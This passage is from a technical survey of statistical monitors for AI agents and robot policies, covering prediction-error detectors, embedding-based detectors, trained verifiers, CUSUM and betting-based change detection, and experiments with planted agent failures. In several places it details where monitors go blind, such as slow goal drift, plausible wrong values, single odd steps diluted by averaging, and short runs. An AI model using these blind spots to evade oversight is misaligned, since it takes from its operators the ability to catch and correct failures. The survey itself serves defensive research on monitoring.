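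PEDM does not test whether an action was normal, because the action is an input to its prediction. If the invoice agent changes a bank account number and the system replies "record updated", a good model would predict that reply, however unusual the change was. PEDM can also miss an unfamiliar state. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes changed surroundings from states that the agent met too rarely in training, and argues that PEDM cannot identify such rare states. For example, a robot may enter a corner it has never visited, where the laws of motion still hold and the predictions remain accurate.

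Disagreement between the networks can help here, because networks trained on the same kind of data often disagree more where examples were scarce. Mittag and colleagues define disagreement as the average squared distance of the networks' predictions from their mean. This score needs only the current state and the proposed action, so a monitor could compute it before the agent acts, whereas a prediction error needs the outcome. Taking the smallest error, as above, can even hide disagreement, because widely spread predictions are more likely to include one that is close to the outcome by luck.

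Predictions can also reach further ahead. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, to predict each feature of the observation from its past values. To look Δ steps ahead, a network feeds its own predictions back in as if they were observations. The score at step t is the average absolute difference between what the agent observes and what an ensemble predicted Δ steps earlier, with eight samples from each of five networks:

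Aₜ = (1/40) Σ |oₜ − ôₜ|

Unlike PEDM, these networks do not take the action as input, so a change in either the policy's behaviour or the environment can raise the score.

The researchers tested horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps in seven simulated environments, including walking robots and a lunar lander, with four kinds of sensor fault and four changes to the physics. The horizon made little difference on average across all faults, but longer horizons were much better for slow sensor drift and worse for sensors that suddenly went dead.

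Drift is easier to detect with a longer prediction horizon. If a reading rises by 0.01 per step and the network predicts no change, the error is 0.01 one step ahead but 0.2 twenty steps ahead. A one-step predictor starts from the drifted reading each time, so its error never includes the accumulated change. The advantage of a longer horizon is smaller in practice because ordinary prediction errors also grow with the horizon. Its size in the experiment is also uncertain. Danesh and Fern report a perfect average AUROC across all sensor faults at Δ = 1 in three environments, so drift must also have scored perfectly there.

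They also describe Δ as a minimum detection delay, and with longer horizons their alarms typically came roughly Δ steps later. But their formula does not require this delay when a sensor fails suddenly, because a prediction made before the failure can be compared with the first faulty reading.

Replacing the detector's memory with a fixed window of recent observations lowered the AUROC at Δ = 1 from 0.89 to 0.78 for a two-link pendulum and from 0.87 to 0.80 for a four-legged robot. But the detector raised false alarms on about 10 per cent of normal steps, which Danesh and Fern consider too many for practical use. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM tied with this detector on Danesh and Fern's own tests and beat it on nearly all the tests with altered physics that Haider and colleagues added.

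### Reconstruction and task match

Most office agents have no numerical state to predict. Detectors for them often convert the text of each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) averaged the embeddings of all steps, used three standard one-class detectors to look for unusual averages, and found that this worked poorly.

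Averaging fails because it dilutes a single odd step. If one of n embeddings moves by a distance d, the average moves by d/n. The normal variation of the average also shrinks, but only to σ/√n, where σ is the variation of a single step and the steps are independent. The signal relative to the noise is therefore

(d/n) / (σ/√n) = d / (σ√n)

When scores are averaged over a 16-step run, a single unusual step stands out a quarter as much as it would on its own. But if every step is slightly off, including more steps makes the shift clearer. Averaging also discards order, so a run in which the agent pays before checking the invoice has the same average as one in which it checks first.

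Advani's own detector reads the steps in order. A recurrent network compresses the sequence of step embeddings into 128 numbers, and a second network tries to reconstruct the original embeddings from them. Such a pair is called an autoencoder. A third network converts the description of the task into another 128 numbers. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

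The reconstruction loss is the average squared difference between the original step embeddings and the reconstructed ones. As the autoencoder practises only on normal runs, it should reconstruct familiar sequences well and strange ones badly. The contrastive loss places each task near its own run and away from runs that belong to other tasks:

L_contrastive = max(0, d(task, own run) − d(task, other run) + 1)

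If the task is 0.4 from its own run and 0.9 from another, the loss is 0.5, and it reaches zero only when the other run is at least 1.4 away. Training with this loss helps catch a coherent sequence that belongs to the wrong job. But the other runs come from different tasks, so the loss does little to train the model to tell a correct invoice run from a slightly wrong one.

The training set held 5,752 normal runs from two public collections, one of written commands in fields such as banking and one of structured tool calls. To make abnormal runs, Advani had GPT-5 insert between one and three invalid steps into normal ones. The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of abnormal runs that raise an alarm):

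F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | F1 on runs with planted errors | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o Mini as judge | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| Autoencoder on averaged embeddings | 0.69 | Not reported |
| One-class support vector machine on averaged embeddings | 0.55 | Not reported |
| Isolation forest on averaged embeddings | 0.53 | Under 1 ms |

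The test contained 1,000 normal and 836 abnormal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would score an F1 of 0.63. Two of the three methods that use averages scored lower. In a separate test on validation data, F1 was 0.82 with the contrastive loss alone, 0.75 with the reconstruction loss alone, and 0.92 with both. The detector was weaker on long runs, with an F1 of 0.87 on runs of 11 or more steps and 0.96 on runs of two to five. Advani attributes this to compressing every run into 128 numbers.

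These results depend partly on the planted errors. Advani chose the alarm threshold using runs that GPT-5 had corrupted in the same way as the test runs, an advantage a pure one-class detector would not have. Inserting steps also makes a run longer, and length alone raises the reconstruction error. On two outside collections of failures, the detector flagged 86 and 92 per cent of runs, but neither collection included normal runs for comparison. An unfamiliar log format, rather than a failure, may have triggered some of those alarms.

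Mittag and colleagues warn that a powerful autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs accurately, so its error stays low. Trajectory Guard also takes only actions as input, so it would miss strange results returned by a normal sequence of tool calls.

### Distance from the normal runs

A simpler way to use an embedding is to measure how far it lies from the average of the normal ones. Plain distance is misleading when features vary by different amounts or move together, and Mahalanobis distance corrects for both. Engineers compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the normal data, where Σ records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. Mittag and colleagues give the score as

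zₜ = (xₜ − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (xₜ − μ)

Here xₜ can describe a single state, a state with its action, or a longer stretch of the run. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable when there is too little data to estimate Σ well.

For example, suppose the features are the length of an invoice and the amount of text the agent reads, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the score is 4.2 when λ is negligible. If the invoice is equally long but the amount read is two standard deviations below average, the score is 80. Both points are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the second scores higher because the agent usually reads more when the invoice is longer.

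The score uses only means and pairwise relations. In the XOR example, where all bits and pairs are balanced, every three-bit string scores exactly 3, whether or not it obeys the rule. The method also assumes that normal data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If the baseline has two separate groups of runs, a strange run halfway between them can get a very low score. Long embeddings are also a problem. Advani's have 384 numbers per step, so Σ has 73,920 distinct entries to estimate, more than a few hundred logged runs can support.

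When x describes one state at a time, the detector misses changes in how states follow one another. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a distance score is insensitive to any anomaly that preserves the overall distribution of states. Delayed observations are an example, because each reading is normal but arrives late. When Mittag and colleagues ran their eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander, several found corrupted observations with high accuracy, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions remained difficult to detect.

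### A verifier trained on planted errors

All the scores so far measure distance from normal behaviour in some form. Liu and colleagues took a different approach with TrajAD, a language model trained on labelled examples of both correct and faulty runs. They started from 34,436 correct runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated household tasks, and planted three kinds of error:

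- **Task failure:** flawed reasoning, a wrong tool or invalid parameters.
- **Inefficiency:** loops and detours that leave the result unchanged.
- **Unwarranted continuation:** carrying on after the task is finished or has become impossible.

The step number of each planted error served as its label, so people didn't have to annotate the errors. People who checked 500 examples agreed with the labelled category in 96.2 per cent of cases and with the location in 94.5 per cent.

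The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to read a run and output a verdict and the first faulty step. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty runs, so their figures are not directly comparable with Advani's. A location counts as correct only if the step number is right and the model's description of the error resembles the true one. Liu and colleagues added the description requirement after finding that models could get about 71.5 per cent of locations right, often by guessing the step number.

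| Model and test | Detection, macro-F1 | Correct location |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B, all five domains | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD, all five domains | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B, household tasks | 70.9% | 11.5% |
| TrajAD trained without household tasks, tested on them | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| TrajAD trained on all domains, household tasks | 83.8% | 52.5% |

Detection transfers to household tasks, a new domain, with almost no loss, though finding the faulty step transfers less well. But the household runs contained the same three kinds of error as the training data, made by the same procedure. Measuring how TrajAD responds to novel errors would require leaving one kind out of training and then testing on it.

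A novelty detector estimates how probable a run is under the baseline, while a verifier estimates which of two labelled groups the run resembles more. If the run is unlike either group, the training data do not determine the verifier's output. The detector and verifier can disagree even when both work perfectly, because a novel run may be correct and a routine run may be faulty.

Another risk of manufactured errors is that TrajAD could have learned to recognise writing style as well as mistakes. In every faulty run, a language model chosen by the researchers wrote the steps after the error, while the correct runs come from an existing collection. The high agreement among human reviewers does not rule this out, because they checked the labels and not which clues TrajAD used.

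TrajAD is meant to check the agent's steps so far at fixed intervals, but the results above come from completed runs. Mistakes such as detours may be harder to recognise while the agent is still making them. The table compares what each approach requires.

| Approach | Training data | Access needed | Cost per step | Usable on prefixes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen subsequences | Normal runs | Tool names | A few look-ups in a table | Yes |
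| Sequence likelihood | Normal runs, to fit a model or to calibrate an existing one | Text of the steps and token probabilities | One pass of a model over the new text | Yes, with thresholds that depend on length |
| Prediction error | Normal runs of the trained policy | Numerical observations, plus actions for PEDM | Five small networks, with 1,000 samples for PEDM and 40 for Danesh and Fern | Yes, once the outcome of the step is known |
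| Reconstruction and task match (Trajectory Guard) | Normal runs with their tasks, plus planted errors to set the threshold | Task description and text of the actions | 32 ms for a whole run on a graphics processor | Possible, but Advani reports no test on prefixes |
| Mahalanobis distance | Normal runs, ideally many more than there are features | Embeddings or numerical features | One matrix calculation, plus any embedding | Yes, if the baseline consists of prefixes of similar length |
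| Trained verifier (TrajAD) | Correct runs and labelled errors | Instruction, reasoning, actions and results | One pass of a four-billion-parameter model over the prefix at each check | Designed for it, but the reported scores are for completed runs |

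## When do many small deviations add up to an alarm?

A live monitor risks a false alarm each time it makes a decision, which is after every step. If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent per step, a normal run of 100 independent steps has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Statisticians call this the multiple-looks problem. A stricter threshold for single steps solves it, but the detector then misses nearly all small shifts, as in the earlier 25-step example.

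A running total can recover those shifts, but checking it after every step brings back the same problem. The sum detector in that example checked the total only once, at the end. Suppose it instead compares the total at each step t with 2.33√t, the level that a normal run's total exceeds 1 per cent of the time at that step. Its false-alarm rate over the whole run is then well above 1 per cent, and in an endless run a false alarm is certain. A monitor that accumulates evidence during a run therefore needs a rule designed for repeated checks.

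### From Wald's test to CUSUM

Such a rule can start from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a score is under two hypotheses. Let p₀ be the probability density of scores in normal runs and p₁ their density after some specified change. The evidence from one score is

sₜ = ln [p₁(zₜ) / p₀(zₜ)]

On average this is negative before the change and positive after it. If scores have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the change raises their mean from 0 to δ, the formula becomes

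sₜ = δ(zₜ − δ/2)

so a score counts as evidence of the change only if it exceeds half the shift.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds these values up as the data arrive. It accepts the change when the total reaches an upper limit, rejects it when the total falls to a lower limit, and otherwise waits for more data. But the test assumes that the data follow either p₀ or p₁ from the start, whereas an agent may work normally for fifteen steps and go wrong at the sixteenth. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* credits the solution to E. S. Page, who in 1954 proposed running Wald's test repeatedly and starting afresh each time it decides that nothing has changed. Page suggested zero as the lower limit, and later proofs confirmed that this is the best choice. Dividing the total by δ gives the usual form of CUSUM:

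S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k), where S(0) = 0 and k = δ/2

The monitor raises an alarm when S(t) reaches a threshold h. The allowance k makes the sum drift downwards while scores are ordinary, and the reset at zero keeps the sum from going negative, so a long run of ordinary scores can't offset later deviations.

This example uses k = 0.5, which suits detecting a shift of one standard deviation, and h = 4. The table shows the sum for two runs, each with a constant score.

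| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(t) if every score is 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.2, alarm |
| S(t) if every score is 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first run raises an alarm at step 6, although none of its scores comes near 3. The second never does, because 0.4 is below the allowance.

The reset makes the alarm come sooner when trouble starts late. Suppose five quiet steps score −0.5 each and every later step scores 1.2. CUSUM is at zero after step 5 and raises the alarm at step 11. Without the reset, the sum would have fallen to −5 by step 5 and would not reach 4 until step 18.

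Real scores fluctuate, so "never" is too strong. If scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, a standard approximation gives an average time to an alarm of about 39 steps when the mean is 0.4, and about 340 steps when the mean is 0 and every alarm is false.

CUSUM can only accumulate a change that raises the score, which is why it helped DEXTER but not PEDM to detect correlated noise.

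### Delay against false alarms

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but later true ones. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, treated the choice as a problem of optimal stopping. Let N be the step at which the monitor raises its alarm and ν the last normal step. Lorden's criterion sets a minimum for the average run length, which is the expected value of N when nothing ever changes:

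E∞[N] ≥ 1/α

Among the rules that meet this condition, it prefers the one with the smallest worst-case delay:

sup over ν and over histories x₁, …, x_ν of E_ν[(N − ν)⁺ | x₁, …, x_ν]

The superscript plus means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay. The supremum takes the worst case over every possible moment of change and every possible history before it, so a rule doesn't score better because a run happened to look suspicious before the change. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero.

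Lorden found simple rules that become optimal as false alarms grow rarer. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) reports that CUSUM achieves exactly the smallest possible worst-case delay if the observations are independent and the monitor knows their distributions before and after the change.

With k = 0.5 and h = 4, CUSUM takes about 8 steps on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A detector that tests each score separately takes about 25 steps at a threshold of 2.75, which gives it the same false alarm rate. Raising h from 4 to 5 nearly triples the average time to a false alarm, to about 940 steps, and adds only two steps to the detection delay.

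The average run length was designed for streams that go on indefinitely, such as a production line, and suits an agent's runs less well. A detector that averages 340 steps before a false alarm will still raise one in about a quarter of normal 100-step runs. The average can also hide early alarms. If a detector raises an alarm at the first step of every tenth normal run and never raises one in the other nine, its average run length is infinite.

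An operator may therefore prefer to limit the probability that a normal run ever sets off the alarm. Shin and colleagues show how to do this even for an endless stream, but the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of ν, so a late change takes longer to detect than an early one. A simpler method is available when runs are finite and plentiful.

### Setting the threshold from normal runs

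The simpler way is the one Dubey uses, which is to take the highest score from each of a set of held-out normal runs. It works just as well if the score is the CUSUM total. Let M₁, …, Mₙ be the highest values in n such runs, sorted from lowest to highest. To keep false alarms to a share α of normal runs, the threshold θ is the value with rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If a new normal run comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. It therefore exceeds θ with a probability of at most α. With 99 held-out runs and α = 5 per cent, θ is the 95th value. With fewer than 19, even the largest value is too low, because a new run exceeds it with a probability of up to 1/(n + 1), which is more than 5 per cent. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn ranks into guarantees,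 rests on this argument.

The maximum covers every step, so the method accounts for repeated looks, and also for dependence between steps, which invalidates the CUSUM figures above. The correlation assumed in the earlier table of sums (0.5 between neighbouring steps) triples the variance of the total over a long run. h must then be roughly three times as high to keep false alarms as rare as before, and detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes more than 20 steps instead of 8. An engineer who sets h from the maxima of whole runs does not have to estimate the correlation, because the maxima already reflect it.

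The 5 per cent is an average over all the sets of runs the engineer might have collected. With 19 held-out runs, the true false-alarm rate has a 14 per cent chance of exceeding 10 per cent, and with 99 that chance falls to under 3 per cent.

All this depends on new normal runs resembling the old ones. If the firm starts using the invoice agent for longer jobs, each run has more chances to reach a high maximum, and the false-alarm rate rises. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, considers the assumption hard to justify for deployed language models in general, because users adapt to earlier answers, document sources change, tools create feedback loops, and suppliers update their models. Xie recommends that operators suspend the old guarantees when a monitor detects a new regime, and rebuild them from new data.

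The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it, so finding out how many abnormal runs the threshold catches requires experiments.

### Thresholds that follow the task

A constant threshold high enough for the hardest part of a task is too lax for the rest, so Römer and colleagues set a separate threshold for each point in the run. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which monitors robots that learned from human demonstrations. Its threshold also varies over time, and it uses data only from successful runs.

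The researchers compared several scores, including their own, logpZO. It uses a neural network trained to turn familiar observations into noise with a standard normal distribution. The score is the squared length of the network's output vector, which tends to be too large for such noise when the observation is unfamiliar.

The threshold comes from two separate sets of successful runs:

1. Average the scores of the first set at each time t to get a typical curve μₜ.
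2. For each run in the second set, find its largest deviation from that curve, in units of a scale s(t). The scale can be constant, or it can be wider at times when the scores of the first set varied more.
3. Let h be the 95th percentile of these largest deviations.
4. Raise an alarm when the score at time t exceeds μₜ + h·s(t).

Step 2 takes one number from each run, so the ranking argument applies again, and at most 5 per cent of new successful runs should ever cross the line.

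Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, such as placing a nut on a peg, and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. For the simulations with their main type of policy, they calculated the typical curve from 224 to 296 successful runs and the width from 523 to 693 other successful runs. Each test used 1,000 runs in normal conditions or 2,000 in which the camera moved up by 10 cm partway through. On the real robot, they had 12 to 23 runs for the width. Five of the eight hardware configurations had fewer than 19, which is too few for a 5 per cent guarantee. With 12 runs, the best possible guarantee is 1/13, or 7.7 per cent.

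Balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the robot. This measure is the average of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that do not, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The reported averages use the best-performing score in each test, so an operator who had to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy. The logpZO score was the most consistent, and it usually raised alarms before a successful run would have ended.

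Thresholds set under normal conditions still worked in simulation after the camera moved, but they often failed on the real robot when the towel was crumpled or had a new colour. Most scores then became less accurate, and in some tests nearly every successful run raised an alarm. Recalibrating on successes from the new conditions helped, but an operator can do that only after some runs have succeeded under those conditions. Xu and colleagues add that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures.

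They also tested a time-varying threshold in an earlier detector, STAC, which measures how much a robot's successive plans disagree. The original STAC adds up this disagreement and compares the total with a constant threshold. Because the total also grows in successful runs, the threshold has to be high enough to let a complete run finish without an alarm. On the nut task, where a success took 151 steps on average, the original raised its alarms after 352 steps. With the time-varying threshold, it raised them after 119, and a weighted average of its accuracy on failures and successes rose from 0.38 to 0.76. The new threshold made detection faster in all eight tests but improved the weighted accuracy in only five. When the task was to move a can after the camera had shifted, weighted accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.05.

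FAIL-Detect compares each score with the line separately instead of adding up deviations, so a run that stays slightly below the line throughout never raises an alarm. Its learned scores use only the latest two observations, and Xu and colleagues name the lack of longer history as a limitation. A monitor could add up the deviations by subtracting μₜ from each score, dividing by the normal spread at that time, and feeding the result into CUSUM, with h set from the maximum CUSUM value in each held-out run.

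### Betting against normality

CUSUM in its original form needs to know the distributions before and after the change. A newer family of methods replaces both with a game. A bettor starts with £1 and bets, step by step, that the run is no longer normal. Each bet has a return rₜ whose expected value, given everything so far, is zero or less while the run is normal. If the bettor stakes a fraction λ of the money each time, the wealth after t steps is

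Eₜ = (1 + λr₁) × (1 + λr₂) × … × (1 + λrₜ)

Nobody can expect to profit from such a game, so a large profit is evidence that the run has changed. By Ville's inequality, if the run stays normal, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1 per cent. Likelihood ratios are one example of such wealth, since the expected value of p₁(z)/p₀(z) in normal runs is 1.

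A single game has the same weakness as Wald's test, because the bettor may lose most of the money before the change occurs. Shin and colleagues solve this with an e-detector, in which the bettor starts a new game with a fresh £1 at every step. One version tracks the total wealth M across all the games:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ), where M₀ = 0

In a normal run, the expected total cannot exceed the money put in, which is £1 per step. An alarm requires a total of at least 1/α, so the average number of steps to a false alarm is at least 1/α. For example, with a threshold of £1,000, λ = 0.5 and a steady return of 0.5, each step multiplies the money by 1.25 and the alarm comes at step 24. Another version, closer to CUSUM, tracks only the single game with the most money and needs 31 steps. Shin and colleagues recommend the total, which never raises the alarm later at the same threshold.

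This guarantee does not require independent steps. A high score may make the next high score more likely, as long as the bettor's expected return, taking that into account, stays at or below zero. The method also does not need a full model of normal behaviour. Shin and colleagues applied it to the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 and that the average before any improvement was at most −1. With a threshold of 1,000, the e-detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

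The size of a change is usually unknown, so a monitor can run several e-detectors with different bets and take their average, which is still valid. The survey *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the number of detectors needed depends on the threshold and on how far apart the normal and changed distributions are. Taking the highest value instead of the average is another form of repeated testing, and ten detectors that each raise false alarms on 5 per cent of normal runs could together interrupt half of them.

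Conformal test martingales need no assumption about how the normal data are distributed. A martingale is a sequence, such as the wealth in a fair game, whose expected next value equals its current one. The monitor gives each new observation an anomaly score and a p-value, which is the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, and the monitor breaks ties at random, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The bettor can, for example, multiply the wealth by 2(1 − p) at each step. This factor averages 1 when nothing has changed, and a series of small p-values makes the wealth grow large.

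Steps within an agent's run are not exchangeable. The invoice agent searches the mailbox at the start and pays near the end, so a monitor that ranks all steps together could detect a "change" in every normal run. The method is better suited to a sequence of complete runs with one score each. An update to the agent's model breaks exchangeability there too, but the operator may want to detect such an update.

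### Looking at any time

A clerk may check a monitor at unplanned times, perhaps because a document looks odd, then let the run continue and check again. An ordinary test at step 25 is valid only if someone chose step 25 in advance. Xie points out that repeated prompting and selective use of a model's outputs raise the same issue, and recommends methods that remain valid at any stopping time. A threshold from whole-run maxima lets the clerk check at every step, but only within runs like those in the held-out set. Its false-alarm rate no longer holds if the clerk keeps extending a run because the score is close to the threshold. A single betting game does not have this restriction, because the expected wealth in a normal run is at most £1 whenever the clerk decides to stop.

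With conformal martingales, the decision to stop must depend only on the p-values. A clerk who sees that the first score was exceptionally low can predict a profit, because the second score will probably be higher and have a small p-value. The game is no longer fair to someone with that knowledge. Shin and colleagues note that an automatic alarm at 1/α still has the promised average run length. The restriction matters when people decide whether to stop by combining the wealth with what they have read in the log.

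### Bets that learn what has changed

Every method so far needs someone to choose the score beforehand, which is hard for text and images. A narrow score detects one expected change quickly and may miss others, while a broad one reacts slowly to all of them. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the bettor revise the score as data arrive. Before each observation Xₜ, the bettor uses the earlier data to choose a function fₜ that should be high after the change and low before it. The return compares its value on the new observation with its average over m normal examples Z₁, …, Zₘ, which the bettor never sees:

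rₜ = fₜ(Xₜ) − (1/m) Σ fₜ(Zᵢ)

The average is an estimate of what fₜ would give on normal data, so the game is only approximately fair. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length reaches its target as m grows, if the observations are independent and fₜ is bounded and not too complex. In simulations with 30 normal examples, false alarms were at least as rare as intended. With ten examples, they were too frequent at the strictest target, an average run length of 10,000 steps.

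One bettor converts each observation into an embedding, estimates when the change occurred, and trains a simple classifier to tell later observations from earlier ones. Another uses the language model GPT-4.1 mini to propose yes-or-no questions whose answers may have changed, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. An ensemble averages the two. For comparison, the researchers ran conformal martingales with fixed scores.

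| Data stream | Change | Fastest detector, apart from one told the true shift |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Share that mention atmosphere rises from 52% to 88% | Language-model questions |
| Bird photographs | Share with yellow bills rises from 17% to 64% | Ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Share with white crowns rises from 30% to 95% | Ensemble |
| Clinical notes drafted by AI, with doctors' edits | Supplier updates the model | Ensemble and embeddings |

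The adaptive bettors generally detected changes faster than the fixed monitors at the same nominal false-alarm level, except in the yellow-bill test, where a fixed score based on a written description of the true change was about as fast as the embedding bettor. A similar description of the change in the restaurant reviews worked poorly, so knowing what will change does not guarantee a good score. In the clinical notes, the language model's questions showed that doctors deleted unneeded material less often after the update, which matched the doctors' own reports.

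Zhou and colleagues checked false alarms on unchanged reviews and photographs only for the bettors that did not use a language model. They argue that false alarms are controlled in the same way for bettors that do use one, because the language model chooses features from past data alone and labels each observation separately.

The method is too slow to protect a single invoice run because the bettor placed no bets for the first 30 observations, or 75 in the clinical test. The language-model version cost between $1.64 and $13.59 for a typical stream. Each observation was a separate document, so the independence assumption was much more plausible than for consecutive steps of one agent. The natural use for agents is to treat each completed run as one observation and watch for changes between runs.

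## How well do these detectors work on real agents?

In a preprint from August 2026, Dubey reported one of the most detailed tests of lightweight monitors for language-model agents, covering 2,823 runs in 25 datasets. The agents were three small open models (Qwen2.5 with 7 and 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all much weaker than the best agents of 2026. Dubey planted most of the failures himself. He is inconsistent about how realistic the runs were. He writes in one passage that all 2,823 used real tools and in another that only 770 did, and he mentions mock tools in the limitations.

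### Predicting the next step's telemetry

The monitor uses telemetry, meaning measurements that an outside program can record without access to the model's internal states. The basic version uses 43 numbers per step, split into three channels. Thirty-two represent the text of the step, four summarise how uncertain the model was about its tokens, and seven describe the action, including its type, its duration and whether it returned an error.

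For each channel, an echo-state network predicts the next step's values:

hₜ = (1 − α)hₜ₋₁ + α tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ)

x̂ₜ₊₁ = A [hₜ; xₜ; 1]

Here xₜ is the channel's telemetry at step t, and hₜ is a fading memory of the steps so far. The connections W and V are random and never change. Only A needs fitting, by linear regression on healthy runs. This took 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional recurrent network, which learns all its connections.

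A channel's surprise at each step is its largest squared prediction error, relative to its normal size and averaged over several networks. Each channel has its own CUSUM, which adds up its surprise, and the run's score is the highest of the three sums. Keeping the sums separate prevents the other 39 values from masking a shift in the four uncertainty values. In Dubey's simulations, the separate sums mattered more than the kind of network, and a conventional recurrent network with the same three sums performed better than the echo-state network.

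### Which planted failures it caught

Dubey reports results for nine datasets of real runs, with the threshold set to interrupt about 5 per cent of healthy runs.

| Planted failure | Share caught, from worst dataset to best |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors pile up | 17–100% |
| The agent's goal changes abruptly | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |
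| A tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |

The monitor was much better at detecting changes in what the agent did than changes in what it read. Adding nine measurements of content, such as whether a search result matched the query, raised the share of corrupted-content failures it caught from 27 to 58 per cent. These measurements could not help with a wrong value that looks right, such as an accounting system returning £1,810 instead of £1,180, because nothing in the telemetry reveals the error.

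In Dubey's tests, every monitor based on the surprise of single steps missed slow goal drift, even with CUSUM, because a one-step predictor's predictions shift along with the drift. Only a measure of how consistent the run was with its earlier steps detected the drift, and only weakly.

To see when memory helps, Dubey compared the echo-state network with a Mahalanobis distance that scores each step separately. Across 1,002 runs with planted failures, the network's advantage depended on how much of the run remained after onset:

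| Steps left after onset | Network's advantage in share of failures caught |
|---|---|
| At most 3 | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| At least 9 | 40 percentage points |

The network needs time to accumulate evidence. In the altered-account run, the agent pays four steps after onset, before the network would gain most of this advantage. On two datasets of short runs, a memoryless distance based on the change between steps ranked failures better than the network did, with AUROCs of 0.848 against 0.777 on one and 0.665 against 0.556 on the other.

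Dubey's highest overall result comes from simulated telemetry, where the monitor caught 71 per cent of failures and raised false alarms on 4.4 per cent of healthy runs. A program generated the numbers without any language model, so the monitor was detecting signs of failure that Dubey had designed. He states that he bases no claim about deployment on this simulation.

### A new model needs a new baseline

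When Dubey moved his monitor from Qwen to Llama, its AUROC dropped to 0.527. Recalibration restored it to 0.885, so the Llama runs themselves were not unusually hard to judge. Moving the monitor from the larger Qwen model to the smaller one also reduced the AUROC to about chance. The cause of that drop is less clear, because recalibration raised the AUROC only to 0.556.

The method also worked on Gemini with its own baseline, reaching an AUROC of 0.794. It caught 38 per cent of Gemini's failures, compared with 57 per cent of Qwen's on the same long task. Dubey attributes the gap to timing, because Gemini's runs typically ended four steps after onset, while Qwen's ended after eight. Among runs with similar time left, it caught 53 per cent of failures for Gemini and 56 per cent for Qwen. Removing the token-uncertainty channel made almost no difference in the four datasets where he tried it,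 so a firm whose supplier withholds token probabilities would lose little.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found a similar limit with a different signal. They measured how far a model's internal activations were from their average in successful runs. This baseline did not transfer to a different agent, and they recommend calibrating separately for each deployment, with periodic rechecks.

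### Failures that nobody planted

Dubey also ran the agents 30 times without planting anything, at a high temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random. Eleven runs failed. In seven the agent stopped without an answer, in three it invented a count, and in one it blended retrieved material into an unsupported claim. With their existing calibration, the monitors caught one of the three invented counts. Their AUROC for the natural failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, so the failed runs tended to look more normal than the successful ones.

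One possible reason is that a running sum has less time to grow when an agent stops early. The unusual temperature also matters. Even with a baseline from runs at the same temperature, the monitor raised false alarms on 36 per cent of healthy runs. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but they are reason not to assume that a monitor that catches planted failures will also catch real ones. Dubey preregistered a follow-up, but its 55 runs produced only two invented answers, fewer than his preset minimum of ten, so he draws no conclusion from it.

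A five-line program caught all seven silent stops in those 30 runs, with no false alarms. It checks only whether the final step is empty or is a tool call without an answer.

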